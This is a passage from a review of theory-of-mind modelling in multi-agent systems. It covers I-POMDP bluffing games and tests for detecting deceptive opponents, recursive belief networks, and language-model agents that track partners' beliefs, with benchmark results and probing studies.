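Actions can mislead as well as words. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) studies a buyer who first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller sees which fruit the buyer chose and how far away each one was, then sets prices for a second purchase. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The buyer earns the value of each fruit minus the distance walked or the price paid, and the seller earns the price.

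The levels start at −1, so each number is one lower than in the earlier I-POMDP examples:

| Level | Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Takes the better deal each time, ignoring the seller |
| 0 | Seller | Treats the first choice as honest and prices the fruit accordingly |
| 1 | Buyer | Sometimes picks the less-liked fruit to get a better price later |
| 2 | Seller | Ignores the first choice where such a bluff is cheap |
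| 3 | Buyer | Behaves much like level 1, with little room for new tricks |

Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values them at 0.5 and 9.5. For simplicity, assume the level-0 seller expects buyers always to take the better deal. A naive buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to this buyer and charges about 9, so the buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of 1.

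A level-1 buyer takes the apple instead and loses 0.5. The seller now concludes only that the apple is worth more than 1, and its best price for either fruit is about 5. The buyer purchases the orange and gains 4.5, for a total of 4.

The level-2 seller expects this trick, so it learns nothing from a buyer that takes a very close apple, and it prices both fruits equally. In this example the price is still 5, so the buyer keeps its discount. The seller avoids forming a false belief by being suspicious, but it can't recover the information the buyer withheld. If the buyer walks to a distant apple, the seller takes this as strong evidence that the buyer likes apples.

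A level-3 buyer that departed from the level-1 pattern would face a much higher price for its preferred fruit. It can deceive only in small ways, mainly when the fruits are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues conclude that the benefits of greater depth level off, at least in games like this one.

### Posing as a random player

In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), a deeper agent exploits a gap in the shallower agent's list of models. The two play 12 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, the sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

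The level-0 receiver considers three kinds of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two start near zero and raise their offers after rejections, but one must keep at least 0.1 for itself and the other at least 0.5. The receiver does best to reject the early offers of a sender that responds to rejection, but to accept every offer from a random sender, since rejecting one doesn't affect the next.

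A level-1 sender knows this and pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the other two kinds of sender would be very unlikely to make, and then lowers its offers sharply. The receiver still believes the sender is random, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. On average, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

The second game is zero-sum. Chance selects one of two payoff tables, and in the case described here only the row player knows which. These are the row player's payoffs, and the column player loses the same amounts:

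| Table and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second table, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A naive row player assumes that its opponent chooses at random, so it plays top in the first table and bottom in the second. A level-0 column player uses this to identify the table, then picks the column that pays zero: middle in the first and left in the second. (The paper's text swaps these two columns, but its payoffs give the version here.)

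When the first table is in play, a level-1 row player opens with the bottom row. The column player concludes that the second table is in play, chooses left and loses 4 points. It doesn't notice the loss because the players see their payoffs only at the end. The gap between the two players averages 7 points, close to the 8-point gap in a round where the trick works.

A level-2 column player recognizes the bluff and chooses right, which earns it 2 points against the bottom row. This exploits the level-1 row player, which has no model of an opponent that understands the bluff and so attributes the unexpected moves to chance.

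### Noticing that no model fits

A shallow agent can't work out what a deeper one is doing, but it can check whether any of its models fits what it sees. Alon, Barnby and colleagues add two tests to the I-POMDP. For each model, the agent simulates many games and checks whether the opponent's actions are typical of that model and whether the agent's own total reward falls within the expected range. If a model fails either test, the agent stops using it for the rest of the game.

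The reward test detects the sender that only pretends to be random. Twelve random offers add up to 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. An offer of 0.5 followed by 11 offers of 0.1 adds up to only 1.6, four standard deviations below that average. A receiver using only Bayes' rule would miss this. The test of actions can use file compression, since a sequence that repeats the same offer compresses much better than a random one.

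When no model passes, the agent stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent. In the ultimatum game it rejects every remaining offer, which hurts both players. In the zero-sum game it chooses the row with the best worst case, which is the honest row. The level-2 column player then does best by choosing the column with a payoff of zero, so neither player exploits the other.

The protection depends on the deceiver knowing about the threat. A level-1 sender can simulate the tests, so it still poses as a random sender, but it has to vary its offers and give away more. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. A random sender's offers average 0.5, so a sender that needs to keep 0.5 gains nothing by matching that average. Under most settings it doesn't take part, and neither side earns anything. Even with the less demanding sender,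 some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half.

The check can also raise false alarms. One setting in the experiments accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated games. A truly random sender falls outside that range about 60% of the time at any single check, and the receiver repeats the check every round. (One passage in the paper describes smaller values of this setting as stricter, but in the algorithm larger values are stricter.) After a false alarm, the receiver rejects offers that would have averaged half a unit per round. Alon and colleagues found that no setting was best against all the senders.

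The tests also can't distinguish deception from an ordinary modelling error, such as a wrong prior. The reward test reacts even to an opponent that is more generous than expected, unless the designer changes it. Agents without such tests can also become too suspicious. In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents wrongly concluded that an honest partner was trying to trick them, and lost reward as a result.

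### Where depth stops paying

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, measured the benefit of higher-order reasoning about an opponent in four competitive games, three of them versions of rock–paper–scissors. Their zero-order agent predicts the opponent's next move from its past moves. A first-order agent also considers that the opponent may be predicting it in the same way, and each further order adds another layer. An agent tracks how well each order has predicted the opponent, so it can fall back on a lower order.

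Suppose both players have just played rock, and each gives most weight to the last move. A zero-order player expects another rock and plays paper. A first-order player expects paper and plays scissors, and a second-order player expects scissors and plays rock. A third-order player expects rock and plays paper, the same move as the zero-order player.

To test whether this short cycle limits the value of depth, de Weerd and colleagues also used an "elemental" version with five moves, each beaten by exactly one other. In a third version, rock–paper–scissors–lizard–Spock, two moves beat each move, so the opponent's best reply is harder to predict. They ran 500 matches of 20 games for each pair of learning speeds:

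| Match | Rock–paper–scissors | Elemental version | Lizard–Spock version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order against zero | Clear advantage | Clear advantage | Smaller advantage |
| Second against first | Clear advantage | Clear advantage | Wins if it learns fast enough |
| Third against second | Small advantage | Small advantage | Does well mainly against slow learners |
| Fourth against third | Faster learner wins | Faster learner wins | Mostly the faster learner, with a tiny edge for depth |

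The third-order agent's advantage stays small in the elemental version, so the three-move cycle can't be the main reason the advantage is small. The fourth game, Limited Bidding, requires planning because players bid with five numbered tokens and can use each only once. Overall, the first two orders again bring clear gains, and the third brings little.

Results are similar in trading, where de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij's *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014) found that second-order agents outperformed first-order ones, with diminishing returns at higher orders. But in their *Negotiating with other minds* (2017), where negotiators don't know each other's interests, first-order reasoning helped only a little. Second-order reasoning helped greatly, because it let agents consider how their offers would communicate what they wanted. Their *Higher-order theory of mind is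 especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022) found little benefit from modelling the other side's thinking in highly predictable environments, and more when conditions kept changing.

When agents cooperate, extra depth of reasoning can do harm. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, found that agents built on language models coordinated worse when their depths of reasoning didn't match. Similarly, two people who meet in a narrow corridor can still block each other if both step aside, each expecting the other to walk straight on. Mu and colleagues' agent estimates its partner's depth from earlier interactions and uses this to predict the partner's next action. They tested it in a repeated matrix game, two navigation tasks and a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

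## Neural networks and language models that estimate partners' beliefs

An exact belief update requires the probability of every observation in every state, and a list of everything the partner might believe. In a video game or a simulated household, nobody can write all of this down. A designer can instead train a neural network on recorded games to output beliefs directly, or ask a language model to describe the beliefs in words.

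### Learning one layer at a time

Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to estimate the state of the world and then what another agent believed about it. An agent had only its own observations while playing, but training also used the true state and the other player's history.

The first layer covers the state. A recurrent network reads agent $i$'s observations one at a time and condenses them into a list of numbers, $c_i$. A second network turns $c_i$ into a probability for each state. Training then compares the result with the true state $S$ and adjusts both networks to reduce the penalty

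$$-\log p(S \mid c_i).$$

The penalty is small when the networks give the true state a high probability. Over many games, the correct Bayesian belief has the lowest average penalty, so the networks can approach that belief without an explicit model of how the world works.

The second layer needs a different target, because agent $j$'s beliefs aren't recorded. Agent $i$ runs $j$'s history through its own first-layer network, which gives the belief $i$ would have held in $j$'s place. It draws ten states from this belief and learns to predict the whole set from its own observations. The target for a third layer is ten such sets, or 100 states, and each further layer multiplies the number by ten. Unlike an I-POMDP, these networks can't represent a partner that misjudges how well it hears, because they assume that $j$ draws the same conclusions $i$ would.

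Moreno and colleagues use a version of the tiger game to explain why the target has to be a set. When the first player listens, the tiger growls half the time, always from its true position. A second player further away can hear whether there was a growl but not which side it came from. This player has to guess whether the first player will open a door. After a growl, the first player is certain, so ten states drawn from its belief are all "left" or all "right". If there has been no growl, it gives each side a probability of 0.5, and ten draws all match only 0.2% of the time. A single draw is "left" half the time in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the first player is certain. In the experiments, agents trained on sets of ten solved the game and agents trained on single draws failed. A version with a third player, who had to predict whether the second would commit to a guess, gave the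 same result.

The larger test was Running with Scissors, in which two players collect rocks, paper and scissors on a grid while seeing only a small area around themselves. Their final collections determine the score, as in rock–paper–scissors, so each player needs to work out what its opponent is gathering. Agents with one layer of belief clearly beat agents of the same design trained on reward alone, and also beat agents trained to predict the opponent's actions and observations. The first layer provided much of the benefit of modelling the opponent because the "state" in this test included the opponent's private collection. When agents with one and two layers played in the same population, those with two earned more, but this advantage disappeared when the second layer learned from single draws.

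Many later systems learn only the first layer, as the networks that guess Hanabi hands do. In a food-collecting game where agents see two squares in each direction, the belief network in *ROTATE* (2025) predicted hidden food correctly about 42% of the time and a teammate's position about 36% of the time, compared with 9% for random guesses. Adding the network raised the team's score. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) found that learned beliefs helped most when each agent could infer the state from its own observations. They helped less when an agent had to infer a reward's location from a better-informed partner's movements. The network had learned from agents moving at random, whose movements carried no such information.

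*NestRL* returns to nested reasoning but without explicit beliefs. An agent at each level trains with a fixed set of partners from the level below, and a network condenses their interaction into a list of numbers that helps the agent adapt to its current partner. This list replaces the I-POMDP update, but nobody can read a partner's belief directly from it.

### Agents that write their beliefs down

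A language model can start without this training. Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, asked three agents to defuse five bombs in five connected rooms. Each bomb required coloured wire cutters to be used in a certain order, and the agents started with different cutters. Each agent could see the contents of its own room and its teammates' locations, but learned what teammates had done only through messages.

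In one version, the model also kept a written belief state, a short text listing what it knew about the rooms and bombs. It updated this text after every observation and used it to plan. These are averages over three missions with a limit of 30 rounds:

| Team | Score (maximum 90) | Rounds | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with written beliefs | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
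| Agents trained on the task | 90 | 11.0 | – |
| Central planner with full information | 90 | 6.0 | – |

Part of the gain must come from better memory, since the rest of the prompt held only the rules and the last two rounds. The text did not cover teammates' beliefs, but with it, accuracy rose from 60% to 80% on questions about what a teammate knew, and from 64% to 69% on questions about what a teammate thought the agent knew. Human annotators decided which answers were right. Li and colleagues proposed adding teammates' knowledge to the text as a next step.

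*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoBel-World, a system in which agents record beliefs about each other's beliefs. If Bob tells Alice that there is an apple in the bedroom, she records "Alice BELIEVE Bob BELIEVE apple IN bedroom". She uses these entries to predict Bob's plan, and sends him a message if his plan might conflict with hers or if one of them knows something the other doesn't.

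They compared this with two earlier systems: CoELA, whose agents write a message before each plan, and CaPo, whose agents hold a discussion after certain events. In one test, two agents had to carry objects to a destination:

| Language model | Delivered: CoELA | Delivered: CaPo | Delivered: CoBel-World | Message tokens: CoELA | Message tokens: CoBel-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.2% | 64.6% | 84.6% | 3,735 | 1,475 |
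| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62.9% | 57.1% | 79.7% | 3,000 | 641 |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 79.4% | 85.1% | 2,512 | 901 |

Two rule-based planners with no language model delivered 75.8%, so the gain in deliveries is small compared with the reduction in messages. The gain was larger in household chores that agents did from camera images. With GPT-4o, CoBel-World needed 71 steps, while the better of the other two systems needed 99. CoBel-World also helps when only one agent uses it. A team of one CoBel-World agent and one CoELA agent delivered 73%, compared with 63% for two CoELA agents and 80% for two CoBel-World agents.

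It is less clear how much of this comes from modelling the partner's beliefs. In chores with text observations, the full system took 52 steps. It took 55 with the beliefs written as ordinary prose, and 68 without the belief updates and predictions. But the removed part tracked both the world and the partner, and it also decided when to send messages.

### One guess or several

Wang and colleagues describe their updates as Bayesian in style, but the entries have no probabilities, which is common. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) criticises several earlier systems for reducing the agent's belief to the single most likely state, and instead attaches a verbal estimate of likelihood to each claim. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) acknowledges that its agent's written belief is a symbolic approximation, not a Bayesian one. Both papers concern an agent's belief about its surroundings, but relying on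 a single guess about a partner can be just as harmful.

Suppose Alice and Bob have to fetch an apple and set the table. The apple is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the bedroom. Alice watches Bob search the whole kitchen but can't see what he finds. Bob now knows where the apple is, because if it isn't in the kitchen it must be in the bedroom. As far as Alice can tell, his probability that the apple is in the kitchen is equally likely to be 1 or 0, which averages to 0.5.

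If Alice writes "Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that the apple is in the kitchen", her note is right on average but wrongly implies that Bob is unsure where the apple is. Suppose that helping him search saves ten steps if he is unsure and none if he knows, while setting the table saves six steps either way. Relying on her note, Alice tries to help him search and saves no steps. If she had kept the two possibilities separate, she would have set the table, because Bob knows where the apple is in both. Averaging a team's joint beliefs fails for the same reason in Roth's example.

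An agent that writes down only the most likely possibility can also choose badly. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Bob heard Alice say where the apple is. Repeating the message takes one step, but Bob will waste ten steps if he missed it and nobody repeats it. An agent that acts on the best single guess, "Bob knows", stays silent and loses three steps on average instead of one.

Some systems do keep weighted alternatives. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026), each agent has a probability for every way the team might have divided up the work, and updates it from everyone's actions $\mathbf{a}_t$ and messages $\mathbf{z}_t$:

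$$P(\text{allocation} \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\text{allocation}) \prod_t P(\mathbf{a}_t \mid s_t, \text{allocation})\, P(\mathbf{z}_t \mid \text{allocation}).$$

Suppose two allocations are initially equally likely, and a cook's step towards the chopping board is three times as likely under the first. Seeing the step raises the first allocation's probability to 0.75. If the cook then sends a message that is also three times as likely under the first allocation, its probability rises to 0.9. An agent sends a message when its uncertainty over the allocations exceeds a threshold.

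The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model to predict what a person would do under each possible goal, then scores each goal by how well the predictions match what the person did. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) does something similar for hidden roles in the game Avalon, where its agent beat the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Mu and colleagues run three models of the partner, each with a different depth of reasoning, and use the one with the smallest total error so far. Jian's robots are meant to keep several interpretations of an ambiguous message.

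These alternatives are about a partner's task, goal, role, depth of reasoning or meaning. Asmar and Kochenderfer's coordinator lists the beliefs about the world that a partner could have reached and deletes those that the partner's behaviour rules out. None of the systems here does this, but Moreno and colleagues' second layer comes closer, because each set it generates represents one belief the partner might hold.

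When the possible states are few enough to list, a separate program can update their probabilities. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) computes them exactly outside the language model and passes them to the model, which also lets an operator inspect them. So far it covers only one agent and leaves teams to later work.

Agents can also send each other probabilities instead of conclusions. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, point out that two agents may prefer the same action for different reasons, which they don't reveal by only suggesting the action. In their maze task, agents that exchanged probabilities for each action did better than agents that exchanged proposed actions, provided the probabilities were calibrated (events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time). When the probabilities were biased, the advantage could disappear.

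### A correct estimate and the wrong action

An agent may estimate its partner correctly and still not act on the estimate. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Its system, BayesBeliefAgent, keeps a probability for each job the partner might be doing, such as chopping or washing up. It calculates how likely it would be to make the partner's observed moves if it were doing each job itself, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. If a move is very unlikely under an estimate that had been stable and confident, the agent drops its current plan and prompts its language model for a new one.

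ProAgent, an earlier language-model system, identified the partner's job almost equally often but acted on the knowledge less:

| Kitchen layout | Job identified: BayesBeliefAgent | Job identified: ProAgent | Poor choice despite correct estimate: BayesBeliefAgent | Poor choice despite correct estimate: ProAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 79% | 78% | 20% | 41% |
| Ring | 71% | 71% | 28% | 38% |
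| Forced coordination | 61% | 60% | 42% | 47% |

In the open kitchen, with partners that preferred plating and washing, BayesBeliefAgent averaged 1,533 points and ProAgent 732. BayesBeliefAgent averaged 1,190 when the language model received the probabilities without the interruptions, and 1,405 with the interruptions but no probabilities in the prompt. These averages have standard deviations above 400, so the order is only suggestive. With partners that preferred chopping and cooking, ProAgent scored slightly higher, 388 against 337. Agents trained by reinforcement learning did far better in the ring layout, and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 made little difference overall.

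However, the estimate greatly reduced the amount of planning. An agent that replanned every ten steps scored 1,490 in the same open kitchen, but it replanned 43 times per game, while BayesBeliefAgent replanned only twice.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured how closely changes in language models' beliefs followed exact Bayesian updates, though the beliefs were about opponents rather than partners. In one game, the model knows that its opponent is one of two types. If the first type plays action A 80% of the time and the second 40%, seeing A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type. The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and also trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read beliefs from the models' internal activity.

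The beliefs decoded by the probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five comparisons. Updates to the decoded beliefs were close to Bayes' rule at first, but by the tenth round the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models were reacting too weakly to new evidence. The models also made poor use of these beliefs, since choosing the best action for the decoded belief would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and the prompt for this game required the model to answer with only the letter of its action. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about what a leading model does when it can reason first.

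The same caution applies to *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026). In its game, one agent knows which of two boxes holds a reward and has to guide or mislead another through speech, movement and gaze. The vision-language models tested mostly failed, but none had more than 15 billion parameters. A hybrid system with an explicit module for modelling others succeeded in every condition.

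Language models can still make mistakes when they are given the correct belief. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tests whether language models rely on unreliable partners to the right degree, in tasks where the best policy can be calculated. Giving the models the exact probabilities corrected some mistakes and introduced others.

### Belief tracking or surface cues

Much of the evidence that language models can track beliefs comes from a test that psychologists designed for children. In the test's story, Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and someone moves it to another cupboard. The correct answer to where Maxi will look is the first cupboard, because Maxi still believes the chocolate is there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such stories and their answers are widespread on the internet, and so probably in the training data.

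Researchers therefore altered the stories. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made a container transparent so that the character could see inside, and found that the models of the time often still gave the answer that was right for the original story. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarises the research from those years as showing that models responded to what characters knew, but less reliably than people did, and that small changes to a story could make them answer wrongly.

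Models that reason before answering do much better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), they got the answers completely wrong in only two kinds of altered story. In one, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and gave the standard answer. Claude seems to have responded to a surface cue, but the paper argues that the difference from the standard story is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. Either explanation could account for the two failures, but memorised answers alone can't easily explain the models' success on the other alterations.

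*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) examined the internals of language models and found that the same group of attention heads, the components that move information between words, handled false-belief stories and similar tasks about photographs and computer code. In all these tasks, two states of affairs differ, as when a belief or a photograph no longer matches the world. The paper concludes that the mechanism is neither rote nor specially adapted to reasoning about minds, but leaves open whether the models also reason about minds in some further sense. For an agent deciding whether to send a message, noticing that a partner's information is out of date may be enough. The stories don't test whether a model can work out which of several beliefs the partner holds.

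A probe can also mislead, because it might do the inference itself. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training equally simple classifiers on the raw information in the prompt. These classifiers did nearly as well as the probes at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting. They did hardly better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the model must have done some of that inference. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards a different belief, its play in the repeated games changed in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *TriEx* (2026) also found that changing what agents believed about their opponents changed their decisions.
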